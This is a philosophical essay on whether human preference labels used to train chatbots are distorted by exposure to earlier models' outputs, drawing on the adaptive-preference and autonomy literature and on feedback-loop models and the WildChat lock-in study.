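A developer could try to tell these histories apart by giving Dev good human answers alongside the model's, with similar accuracy, for a few weeks. If he switched to the human answers at once, like the fox when he can reach the grapes, that would suggest adaptation. Elster would say that his preference had changed back, and Baber that he had preferred human answers all along, but neither would treat his earlier label as a good reason to keep such answers from him. A slow change would be harder to interpret, because he might be learning what human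 answers offer or just getting used to them. If he tried them properly and still chose the model's answers, the objection that he had never had the alternative would no longer apply.

Dev's scorn for the neighbour's note is weak evidence that Dev's preferences adapted to what was available, as the fox's did. Elster would expect adaptation to overshoot like this, but someone who had read many bad notes from neighbours might sound just as scornful.

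### Where the fox is a poor guide

Chloe thinks more of what she keeps seeing, which is different from the fox thinking less of what he can't have. Elster distinguishes the two. His list of influences that detract from autonomy includes adaptation to what is possible, to what other people do, and to what one has done in the past. Chloe's habit fits the last of these, and she would have it even with a shelf of plainly written books within reach. Elster also associates thinking more of available options with deliberate planning, but Chloe planned nothing.

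Preference data can't show whether an annotator has come to like one style less or the other more. Suppose she starts out giving headings and plain text a score of 2 each. If her score for plain text falls to 1, as the fox's regard for grapes fell, the gap is 1 and she will choose headings about 73% of the time. If her score for headings rises to 3 instead, as Chloe's did, the gap is still 1 and she will choose headings just as often. Mongin makes the same point about economists' utility functions, which have no absolute zero and so can't distinguish a fall in one option from a rise in its rival. Repeated ratings of each style on its own would help, if the annotator kept using the scale in the same way.

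Scarcity is also less common than the argument needs. An annotator who compares two model answers at a time may still read and hear plenty of human language outside work. The labelling tool limits her options, but that needn't change her preferences. If she prefers a friend's answer to A, and A to B, then "A over B" accurately records her preference. It would be a mistake to read that label as a vote for model writing over human writing. Baber's account of Jayamma applies here, because choosing the better of two poor options doesn't show what a person would choose from a longer list.

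Elster also describes the opposite effect, counter-adaptive preferences, in which people want something because they can't have it. If human replies became rare, some users might value a clumsy handwritten note for its rarity alone. A developer who assumed that people always think less of what is scarce would misjudge what these users want.

Most users are also not deprived in the sense that concerns Sen and Nussbaum. Someone who prefers bullet points has lost none of the goods on Nussbaum's list, and his situation is nothing like a malnourished widow's. But some uses of chatbots come much closer. Suppose people in a town with no doctor give a chatbot's medical advice an average of 90 out of 100, while people in a city, who can compare it with what their doctors say, give it 60. A developer who worked first on the complaints of the least satisfied users would improve the service for the city,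 just as a government guided by complaints would have sent doctors to the widowers. Similarly, a lonely man who has only a chatbot to talk to may say that he doesn't miss friends. He may be coping as well as anyone could, but his high ratings are no reason to train the model to stop encouraging him to meet people.

The sour grapes argument is strongest in these cases, because the missing option matters a great deal, its absence plausibly explains why people are satisfied, and training on their satisfaction could help keep it unavailable. The developer is more responsible if its own product helped drive out the alternative. Such cases may be rare in a dataset full of questions about spreadsheets and recipes, so a developer would have to search for them by topic and by what users can get elsewhere, and the labels don't record the latter.

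The fable has little bearing on the other annotators. Ana learned something, and an objection to Ben's label would have to be about the suggestion on his screen. An objection to Chloe's label would have to show that familiarity is a bad basis for a preference even when the alternative is readily available. She could reply that she knows plain paragraphs well, knows how she came to like headings, and still prefers headings.

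## Does the origin of a preference matter if its holder endorses it?

Chloe replies that she knows how she came to like headings and still prefers them. This is reflective endorsement, which means approving of one's own preference after considering it and how it arose. Ana could give the same reply about citations, with more to support it. If both have considered where their preferences came from and still approve of them, a developer needs a reason to discount those preferences because of their origin.

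### Every preference has outside causes

If models hadn't shaped a preference, something else would have. The philosopher John Christman opens *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) by observing that nobody is self-made or has a will "blossoming out of nowhere". A man who has never used a chatbot may prefer plain paragraphs because a teacher marked down his bullet points, or because he has read the same newspaper for thirty years. If having an outside cause discredited a preference, his would be no better than Chloe's, and the developer would have no preferences left to train on.

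This is a strong objection to discarding labels merely because models influenced them, but it doesn't show that origins never matter. Every belief has causes too, and we still trust a belief about the weather more if it came from looking out of the window than from a hypnotist. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, accepts that none of our preferences is fully our own creation and concludes that we have to distinguish the causal histories that undermine a preference from those that don't.

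Ana's case shows that we can't do this by separating models from all other influences. Without the model that kept sending her to the original documents, she might still accept confident summaries without checking them. A developer who tried to recover the preferences she would have had without it would discard something she learned.

Enoch borrows a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit that helps explain what is good about Ana's history. Object-given reasons for wanting something are about the thing itself, while state-given reasons are about the benefits of wanting it. If someone offered you a lot of money to believe that the number of stars is even, you would benefit from believing it, but the offer wouldn't be evidence that it is true. Ana has an object-given reason for wanting citations, because she wants them for what they let her check. If Dev stopped wanting human answers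 because the wanting was frustrating, his reason was state-given, since it was about his own peace of mind and not about human answers.

Enoch thinks changes like Dev's are irrational in one way, although they may be well worth making, and that this irrationality alone doesn't make the new preference any less the person's own. Chloe seems to have had neither kind of reason, since her liking simply grew. Like Colburn, Enoch doesn't think a preference is worse merely because it formed unnoticed.

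### Bruckner's test and what ratings leave out

Two years before his reply to Colburn, Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in general. He argued that many preferences other philosophers reject as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. In his view, the test is whether the holder endorses the preference on reflection. If she does, the fact that she adapted to her options is no reason to give it up.

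The test gives a sensible result in one of Enoch's examples. A teenager wants above all to compose great music, learns that she lacks the talent, and becomes a decent philosopher. In time she comes to prefer philosophy, and would choose it even if she somehow gained the talent for music. If she is glad of the change, it is hard to see why anyone else should object to it.

Bruckner's test can also count against a preference. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery but is embarrassed by enjoying it would fail the test, even if she rated the flattering answers highly. Dev might pass if he knew that he had only ever had model-written answers and was content with that. Bruckner acknowledged that the idea of reflective endorsement needs more work. Not just any reflection is enough, because people can endorse plainly irrational preferences, but requiring full information about every alternative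 would ask too much. It is therefore unclear how much Dev would have to learn about human answers before his endorsement counted.

A developer can't apply this test to ordinary preference data, which records what people chose but not what they thought of their choices. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) makes a similar complaint about recommender systems, the algorithms that select what people see next on social media. He relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one.

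In a simplified scoring formula that Brown reproduces, a post earns points equal to the probability that the user will like it, plus 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share, and 4 times the expected viewing time. It loses points if it is likely to be clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. Nothing in the formula represents what the user would like to want. If someone stops at a video for twelve seconds, the system records the same twelve seconds whether she enjoys such videos, thinks them a waste of time, is watching in disgust, or has looked up to talk to her husband.

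Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Without being paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that people's behaviour can differ from what they want for themselves, though the experiment studied how long people use their phones, not which answers they prefer.

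Comparing two answers is more deliberate than twelve seconds of viewing, but asking people "Which is better?" doesn't establish whether they endorse their preference. A developer who wants to know that will have to ask "Are you glad that this is what you prefer?" The answers will still need careful interpretation, because people can endorse a choice they never made. Most of Wu's participants let a swapped reply pass as their own choice, and some praised it.

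Brown also thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. In his example, Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, notices his feed is full of content for LGBTQ+ people. He concludes that he behaves like a member of that community and decides to explore this side of himself. Brown points out that Hao may be wrong about the cause, since he might see those posts because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood where many LGBTQ+ people live.

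Software prompted both Ana and Hao to discover something. Ana's discovery is more secure because it doesn't depend on why the model behaved as it did. Even if the model recommended the original documents because of some accident of its training, she could still open them and see that the summaries were wrong.

### Is adaptation what makes such preferences bad?

Dale Dorsey makes a more general objection to the debate in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are problematic.

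He criticizes how philosophers use these examples. Preferences generally count in morality, in theories of what is good for a person and in political justice. Adaptive preferences look like exceptions, so philosophers have treated them as a reason to adjust their theories. Such adjustments would be justified only if the adaptation explained what was wrong in these cases.

Two comparisons based on Enoch's examples suggest that it doesn't. The first is between the would-be composer and a woman in a deeply patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. Both adapted their preferences to the options open to them, but only the hungry woman's preference seems troubling. The second comparison is between the hungry woman and another who starves herself for her husband's sake because a book persuaded her to, although she had every other option. This woman didn't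 adapt to a lack of options, but she is just as malnourished, and getting what she wants does just as little for her health. Since adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a preference troubling, something else seems to explain the trouble, such as the malnutrition or the injustice.

However, the comparisons don't rule out that adaptation does harm only when combined with deprivation, for instance by stopping people from demanding what they lack. Similarly, a match won't start a fire without oxygen, and fires can start without matches, but a match may still be part of why a particular barn burned down. Adaptation could also be a warning sign. A doctor who learns that a patient has never lived without pain has reason to ask more questions when he says he feels fine.

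Elster's objection about circularity also still holds, because it concerns one use of a preference, not the preference's quality. Dorsey's argument implies that developers would be using the wrong criterion if they sorted labels into adaptive and non-adaptive. It would be better to ask directly whether people are missing something important or believe something false.

### When the endorsement has the same source

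Bruckner's test assumes that people can step back from a preference and judge it. But whatever shaped the preference may also have shaped the standards they judge it by, as with Colburn's woman who wanted to stop resenting the washing-up. In Enoch's example, the hungry woman identifies completely with her sacrifice, and none of her desires, at any level, conflict with it. Nothing is wrong on Frankfurt's approach, which tests for conflict between a person's desires and her higher-order desires. But Enoch thinks her harmony makes her less autonomous, because it shows how deep the oppression goes.

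Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes how a person's endorsement of a preference could also adapt to their circumstances. A gay man grows up in a religious community that abhors his sexuality and comes to prefer relationships with women. Because the community also limits what kind of person he can be, he then comes to prefer having that preference, and later to prefer being someone who prefers having it.

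Chloe's case is less serious, but if someone asked her why she approves of her taste for headings, she might say that good answers are easy to scan. She may have learned that standard from the same chatbots.

On historical accounts of autonomy, whether a person is autonomous depends partly on how she acquired her preferences, not only on whether she endorses them. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, describes the thought experiment behind these accounts. Two people have the same beliefs, desires and abilities, but one acquired them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. Both would endorse what they want and give the same reasons, so anyone who thinks that only one of them is autonomous has to explain the difference by their histories.

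### Would the person have resisted?

Christman's test from 1991 has three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
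3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality is undemanding. It rules out obvious contradictions among her beliefs, and preferences that run in a circle.

This is a test of how a preference formed, so someone can fail it while being happy with the result. Ana passes easily, because she watched her view of summaries change and had no objection. Ben fails if he would have refused to let a suggestion decide for him. Chloe's case is harder to judge. The cheerful openings irritated her at first, and if she had noticed the irritation wearing off, she might have switched to a plainer chatbot or been relieved.

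In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, Christman (1993) admits both difficulties that Chloe raises. What someone would have done in a hypothetical situation may depend on irrelevant accidents, and people can judge a process and its result differently. Christman writes that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques of his crotchety old teacher. Similarly, Chloe could resent the way a style wore her down and still be glad that she can now enjoy it.

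Christman later replaced this test. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes the new version, under which a person is autonomous with respect to a trait if she is competent to act on it, can reflect on it critically, and would not be alienated from it after sustained, undistorted critical reflection, under a variety of conditions, on the trait and the history that produced it. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that the trait had no place in an acceptable story of her life.

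Quante finds the word "alienated" ambiguous. If it means violently rejecting the trait, nearly everyone passes the test. If it covers any lack of wholehearted approval, the test is too demanding for people to meet, which was Christman's own complaint about earlier theories. Weimer objects that a person's answer to the hypothetical question depends on their present psychology, so the brainwashed twin would give the same answer as the ordinary one.

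The new version is also about a person's basic values and commitments. It has little bearing on headings, but it would apply to someone who had come to leave every moral decision to a chatbot.

### Could the person give it up?

Mele adds that a person has a desire autonomously during some period only if she is able to shed it, or is unable to but does not rationally judge that it would be best to do so. Weimer recounts Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous and tries to get rid of the desire, but she can't. Mele concludes that she no longer has the desire autonomously, even though she knowingly chose the process that produced it.

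In a 1995 book, Mele gave a different test for when a desire is compelled and so not authentically the person's own. Two of its requirements are that the person acquired the desire in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and that the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. Those capacities include revising her values and identifying with some of them after informed reflection.

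Habituation may well have bypassed Chloe's capacities, since she never considered whether to like headings. But a month of reading plain paragraphs might change her taste back, in which case Mele's second requirement is not met. A user who concluded that he would be better off not wanting a flattering chatbot, but couldn't stop wanting one, would be in Alice's position. Some people who wanted GPT-4o back may have been in that position too, though nobody has tested this.

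In *Beyond History*, Weimer proposes that the person must also remain disposed and able to review the desire when relevant new evidence appears, and able to give it up if it fails that review. If Ana learned that models often cite documents that don't support their claims, she would meet this condition if she stopped being impressed by citations she hadn't opened, and fail it if she kept choosing whichever answer had the most citations.

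### Injustice in the causes

Enoch doubts that any morally neutral description of a preference's history will identify the bad cases. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions, which violate the holder's own rights or entitlements, shaped it in the appropriate way. This holds even if the holder endorses the preference. By this test, Aesop's fox loses no autonomy when he stops wanting grapes that hang too high for him to reach. If Aesop had stolen grapes that the fox was entitled to, and the fox had then stopped wanting them, the fox's new preference would not be autonomous.

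The phrase "in the appropriate way" has to exclude cases where an injustice causes a preference but the fact that it was unjust seems irrelevant. For example, a kidnapper locks a man for years in a room that contains little except a piano, and the man grows to love playing and still loves it after his release. Enoch admits that he can't say exactly what distinguishes such cases from the ones the phrase should include. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

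His one exception is that people can make a preference their own by endorsing it later, perhaps once they understand what was wrong with its origin. But the endorsement must itself be autonomous, so the exception wouldn't help someone whose standards came from the same injustice.

Most of chatbots' influence on taste seems innocent by this test. Nobody violated Chloe's rights by showing her headings. Training the model on pirated books would have wronged the authors, not her. Training it on her private messages without permission would have wronged her, but her liking for headings would be like the prisoner's love of the piano. The test would matter more if a company had deceived people about the help available elsewhere and they had stopped wanting that help as a result.

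A lack of autonomy also doesn't settle what others may do. Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the final say over one's life, and thinks that overriding an adaptive preference can still deny someone that final say. He also doubts that the fox's abandoned preference still gives others a reason to act on it. If we could easily fetch the grapes, we might have a reason to, but only because the fox might enjoy them. This is another reason not to count Dev's label as a vote for human writing.

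One of Pettigrew's counterexamples to Enoch's test is a gay man who prizes self-reliance and lives in a violently homophobic society. He can't change the society alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. He comes to value working with them so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed by himself. Oppression produced this preference by closing off the alternative, yet Pettigrew is reluctant to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

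*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) suggests looking at how a preference was formed. In its example, Holt never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and a partner's pressure. While looking after the child, Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as a way of forming a bond. If Holt then agrees to a second child, the consent is fully effective, because the preference came from paying attention to its object. Consent carries less weight when people adopt a preference to avoid punishment, or when their society has hidden other ways of thinking from them.

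Pettigrew writes about consent under unjust social pressure, so his account applies to annotators only by analogy. Ana paid attention to sources and to what they did for her. Chloe had two years of exposure to headings but may have given them little thought. If Dev has never seen a good human answer, he lacks the alternatives he would need to make up his own mind.

### Shaped by the party being judged

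Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's test threatens to be circular. If a society produces exactly the preferences it then satisfies, whether it is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are of the bad kind, and on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew doesn't discuss AI, but a company could do something similar if one of its chatbots gave people a preference and the next got high ratings by satisfying it.

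The ratings have a problem whether or not such a company treats people unjustly. A narrower principle would be that a preference is weaker evidence of how well someone has performed if that same party shaped it. This can hold even if the preference isn't defective. Chloe's taste may reliably predict what she will enjoy reading tomorrow but still be a poor guide to whether the company that gave it to her writes better answers than its rivals.

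A judge might have to decide a patent dispute between two engine makers, one of which ran the course where she learned engineering. Even if she is honest and well informed, and on reflection thinks the course was excellent, the other company would be right to ask for a different judge. It wouldn't have to show that she has made a mistake or that its rival meant to influence her. She may have learned that rival's way of building engines as the standard way. Her approval of the course can't rule this out, because she is judging the course by standards she learned on it.

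A principle that broad would also discredit students' ratings of their own teachers. In the first week of a statistics course, a student may find her lecturer pedantic for refusing to draw conclusions from a sample of eight. By the end, she may admire him for it. He taught her the standard she now rates him by, and it improved her judgement. But a lecturer can also earn good ratings by getting students used to jokes and easy exercises.

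Some lessons can count against the person who taught them. A student who has learned to distrust small samples will notice when the lecturer relies on one, whereas a student who has learned to expect jokes will be pleased by them however bad the statistics are. The principle should therefore discount a preference only to the extent that the judged party's influence would have raised that party's own rating whether or not it performed well.

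On this version, Ana's preference counts as much as before, since she would mark down even the model that taught her to check sources if it cited a document that didn't support its claim. Chloe's preference counts for less, because she may now favour answers with headings even when their advice is bad. If headings also help her find what she needs, her preference partly reflects how well the answer works.

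A made-up example shows how the distortion can reverse a result. Suppose lecturer X deserves 70 out of 100 and lecturer Y deserves 75, and students add 10 points for the style they are used to. X's students give X 80 and Y 75, so X appears 5 points better. Y's students give X 70 and Y 85. Averaged across two equal classes, X gets 75 and Y gets 80, which restores Y's true lead of 5. The bonuses cancel only because each lecturer has a class and the bonuses are equal. If nearly every annotator learned to read answers from chatbots that write alike, there would be no comparable group used to another style to offset the bonus, and collecting more labels from the same people would not remove it.

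Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The company acknowledges in it that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so Anthropic likewise does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. It does want to know where Claude disagrees.

A model's objection to a document it was trained on deserves more weight than its approval, because the training should make approval more likely whether or not the document is any good. The same applies to people who have grown used to a product. If Chloe still found the cheerful openings irritating after two years of daily use, a developer should give her complaint more weight than it would have given her approval.

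## When approval confirms itself

A high rating is evidence of quality because people would probably have rated a worse model lower. Exposure to a model's outputs can weaken that connection. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer thinks a new style of answer has a 50% chance of helping readers. Newcomers approve of the style 80% of the time if it helps them and 40% of the time if it doesn't, so one newcomer's approval raises the chance that it helps to 67%. Readers who are used to the style approve 95% of the time if it helps and 80% of the time if it doesn't, so approval from one of them raises the chance only to 54%. A complaint from one of them is slightly stronger evidence than a newcomer's, lowering the chance to 20% rather than 25%.

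Thousands of ratings solve this problem only if the developer knows what to compare them with. An unhelpful style gets 80% approval from people who are used to it, and a developer who still compared that with newcomers' approval rates would mistake it for a success.

### Predictions that make themselves true

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* calls the general problem "errors without error signals". In its example, two police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, and neither knows that a software bug has made the forecasts random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. They record more crime there because more of them are looking, so after a month the forecasts seem accurate. The other captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hard shifts, and patrols every area as heavily as before. Her crime figures don't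 match the forecasts, so she learns that something is wrong.

A company that trains chatbots on its users' ratings could end up like the first captain. Its reward model predicts that users will prefer headings, so training makes headings common. If users then grow to like what they see every day, they will favour headings in the next round of ratings too, even if the original prediction came from an accident in the first dataset.

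The same article distinguishes two ways a teacher's prediction that a pupil will succeed can be self-fulfilling. The teacher may set harder work, so that the pupil learns more, or may just mark the pupil's essays more generously. Chloe's thumbs-up for headings would look the same whether headings now help her more or she is only rating them more generously.

Philosophers have made a related complaint about recommender systems. Researchers in that field usually say that the systems estimate what users prefer and recommend items accordingly, which is supposed to benefit users because people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that this justification is defective. They say the field has no coherent account of how choices relate to preferences or preferences to welfare, and relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural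 science and philosophy have contradicted. They also question whether recommender systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

Self-fulfilling prediction, one of the topics they list, makes this doubt concrete. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. The click partly reflects the video's position on the page, even though it seems to confirm the prediction. If the platform had promoted another video, the visitor might have clicked on that one. The platform would then be reasoning in a circle if it cited the click to defend its choice of video, much as Elster thought it circular to defend the fox's exclusion by citing his distaste for grapes.

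Only part of this carries over to chatbots. An annotator usually sees both answers but not the reward model's prediction, so the prediction can't cause the choice the way a prominent position causes a click. It can only affect later choices by shaping the next model, whose answers then change people's taste. That takes much longer, and researchers have yet to demonstrate it for styles of answer. The complaint about welfare applies to a developer who claims to serve users by giving them whatever they rate highly, but not to one who uses annotators to extend the designers' judgement.

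Chatbots may pose a harder problem than recommender systems in one respect. Recommender systems tailor their output to each user, but today's language models mostly learn from all users collectively, as Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) note in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. If everyone's taste moves in the same direction, a developer has fewer unaffected people for comparison.

### A worked model of the loop

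A simple model shows how this could happen without any warning in the ratings. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let m be the share of a chatbot's answers that have headings, and p the share that people would like to have headings. Their baseline preference, the one they would have without exposure to the chatbot, is b. People's preference in round t is a mixture of this baseline and what the previous model did:

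p(t) = (1 − s)b + s × m(t−1)

The strength of the model's influence, s, runs from 0 to 1. The developer trains each new model to match people's current preference but always misses by a small error, e, in the same direction:

m(t) = p(t) + e

To find where the model settles, put the first equation into the second and set m(t) and m(t−1) to the same value, m:

m = (1 − s)b + s × m + e

(1 − s)m = (1 − s)b + e

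m = b + e/(1 − s)

Suppose people originally want headings in 30% of answers, so b = 0.30, and e = 0.05. If s = 0.5, the model settles at 0.40, which is 0.10 above the baseline. If s = 0.9, it settles at 0.80, which is 0.50 above. But people's preference has followed the model, to 0.35 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. In both cases the model exceeds what people now want by 0.05, as it did in the first round. A developer who measures only how well the model matches current preferences will not detect the drift.

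Comparing the model with an older one would make the result more misleading. At s = 0.9, people who now want headings in 75% of answers would be nearly satisfied with a model that uses them in 80%, and would find the original model, which uses them in 30%, far too plain. The developer would record a large improvement, although people with the baseline preference would have chosen the original. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning from steering, and here people prefer the new model mostly because earlier models steered them towards headings.

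Influence alone causes no lasting drift in this model. If e = 0 and s = 0.9, a first model that is 0.20 above the baseline is only about 0.07 above it ten rounds later. Errors that vary at random around zero would make the model wander around the baseline without pushing it steadily one way. But at s = 1, the baseline no longer pulls people back. An error of 0.05 then adds 0.05 to the drift every round, and the drift continues unless it reaches a natural limit, such as headings in every answer.

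Much therefore depends on whether real training has a consistent error. Word choice may be an example, since Juzek and Ward's preference-trained model heavily favoured certain words while people showed at most a slight preference for them. However, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly fine-tuning models on documents rarely amplified their traits. It identifies preference training as a more plausible route to drift, because users may reward a little more warmth or flattery each time, but notes that they may stop liking a trait when it becomes extreme. The worked model leaves out this effect, and real users might well object before 80% of answers had headings.

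*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies nearly the same equations and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Watch time then depends partly on the prediction and partly on a "stable signal", such as the video's quality, which the model doesn't affect. Hardt proves that if each round of training includes a large enough penalty on big predictions, the predictions converge to the direction of the stable signal, however strongly the model influences people. The platform may get the watch times wrong but still rank the videos correctly.

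That is reassuring only if the stable signal is worth finding. A constant training error doesn't depend on the previous model either, so it enters the equations the same way the baseline does. At s = 0.9, the baseline contributes 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.03, to each new model and the error contributes 0.05, so most of what doesn't come from the previous model is error.

Hardt also shows how to measure the influence from a few rounds of training. If the worked model starts at the baseline with s = 0.9, it rises by 0.05, then 0.045, then 0.0405. Each rise is 0.9 times the one before, so the developer can get s from the ratio, then calculate the baseline from people's current preference and the previous model's behaviour. But Hardt finds that the method fails when the influence or the stable signal varies over time, and companies change a great deal between one model and the next.

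Some models of the loop have no baseline. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users pick their favourite from several outputs, the next model learns from their picks, and users' taste moves towards that model's typical output. If the developer trains only on these picks, an output with a big enough head start eventually crowds out all the others, and users come to prefer it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such outcomes to echo chambers, because the data that results from deploying a model gives no reason to change it, even if a better model exists.

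Wei and colleagues prove that mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source leads the system to the same outcome wherever it starts. That prevents an early accident from determining what everyone ends up liking, but the outcome may not be good, since it depends on which outside data the developer chose. The data would also have to be independent of the models, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that newly collected human data still can be.

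### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs that a loop like this is already operating. They define lock-in as a set of beliefs or values becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They focus mainly on beliefs and hypothesize that the loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false ones.

Their mathematical model shows how this could happen to reasonable people. Everyone estimates the same quantity, using their own measurements and a chatbot's opinion. The chatbot has learned from everyone's opinions, but each person treats its answer as independent evidence and so counts their own earlier opinion twice. The chatbot learns from the resulting overconfidence and passes it on. Whether this loop reinforces itself depends on the product of three numbers: the number of users, the weight the chatbot gives each user,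 and the weight each user gives the chatbot. If the product is above 1, the group never settles on the true value. With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. Lock-in therefore looks almost unavoidable for a product with millions of users, although the researchers point out that people tend to give each person less weight as a group grows.

They also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents began with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will be good for future generations. In each round, an "authority", played by the same model, read all the agents' statements and broadcast a summary, and the agents revised their views. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice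 Ruth Bader Ginsburg, their average rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9.

I wouldn't rely much on this simulation to predict how people behave. The researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority, gave them no new evidence and had GPT-4.1 Nano play every part, so the agents may have drifted towards opinions the model already tended to express. The simulation does show that a group can end up at an extreme even when the authority has no information beyond what the group told it.

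The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models over a year, through a site offering access to them. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that seemed automated. They had a language model list the concepts in the rest and arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with similar ones close together. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts drawn from it at random tended to be far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

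If new versions narrow what people talk about, the trend in diversity should bend downwards when the site switches to a new version. On the main measure, it did at all three switches the researchers could test, one involving GPT-4 and two involving GPT-3.5. Other measures mostly agreed for two of the versions and gave mixed results for the third. But over the whole year, people's messages on these subjects became less diverse with GPT-4 and more diverse with GPT-3.5, so the data doesn't show a general narrowing.

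The bends could have arisen because different people started using the site, so the researchers followed between 181 and 272 of the heaviest users, depending on the measure. They controlled for each user's identity, the date, language, conversation length and how much the person used each model, among other things. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but the result was statistically significant on only two, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. The p-value on the main measure was 0.07. On the two significant measures, each update was associated with a fall of about 0.1, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation of the variation that the analysis left unexplained. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

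Other explanations remain. People may have moved some kinds of task from one model to another, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on moral and political subjects. Competitors' releases could have drawn some users away, but they did not coincide with the switches. A new version might also deflect political questions more often, so users raise fewer of them. That would influence users, but it wouldn't require a loop, since a version trained on no user data could have the same effect. The researchers couldn't observe what OpenAI had trained each version on. They call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't sure why diversity fell.

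The analysis also measured what people wrote about, not which answers they preferred, so we can't use it to estimate s for a taste such as Chloe's. AI companies could find out more by randomly assigning users to different versions and following them for longer, as Qiu and colleagues suggest.

### When the influence is an improvement

Losing diversity is not always bad. When people gave up the belief that the sun goes round the earth, their opinions became less diverse and more accurate. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can improve poor decisions and show people alternatives they would not have considered. In the worked model, moving 0.50 away from the baseline is a loss only if the baseline was better. If m were the share of answers with citations, and chatbots had taught people to check sources as Ana did, a developer should welcome the change.

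This is why a developer can't solve the problem by removing every effect of earlier models. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen suggest that a tool for predicting how defendants will behave would ideally use only the causes of crime that don't depend on its predictions. That seems fair to a defendant, who shouldn't get a worse score because of what an earlier score did to him. Applied to preferences, the same rule would discard Ana's lesson as well as Chloe's habit.

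Developers can't use agreement or confidence to tell improvement from lock-in either. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, people can become confident and agree with one another whether they are right or wrong, and only comparing their beliefs with the true value shows which. Developers need a similar comparison with an outcome other than approval. In medicine, Van Amsterdam et al. (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can predict well after doctors start using it and still harm patients. They argue for judging such models by their effects on treatment and health.

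For the answers about rice, the developer could extend the month-long habituation trial, in which random groups of new users would get either answers with headings and citations or plain answers. Both groups would then choose between pairs of answers in which one gives dangerous advice, for instance that reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter. The dangerous answer would have headings and citations in half the pairs and be a plain paragraph in the other half. If the group used to headings and citations picked the safe answer more often across all the pairs, the month would have improved their judgement. If they did better only when the safe answer had headings, and worse by the same amount when it didn't, they would have acquired a habit of rating answers with headings higher, whatever the advice.

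This check depends on an answer key that neither the model nor its users can influence. Microbiology provides one for rice. On the death penalty, a developer could test whether people who changed their minds now know more of the relevant facts, but the facts wouldn't settle which opinion is better. There may be no right answer at all about whether Answer A's friendly opening is better. If a month of friendly answers leaves people just as good at spotting bad advice but fonder of friendliness, the check will show no change in their judgement. The developer will still have to decide whether to follow people's earlier taste or their current one.

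## Earlier, later or unexposed preferences: which should count

A developer that distrusts Chloe's current taste for headings needs something else to train on. It could use the taste she had two years ago, when headings irritated her. It could wait and let her judge in hindsight, or try to work out what she would like today if she had never used a chatbot.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical framework for comparing options like these. They consider an AI system that serves one person whose preferences may change, and they assume that the developer knows exactly how those preferences respond to everything the system does. No real developer knows that, but if a problem remains even under this assumption, more data won't solve it.

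### A decision process in which the judge can change

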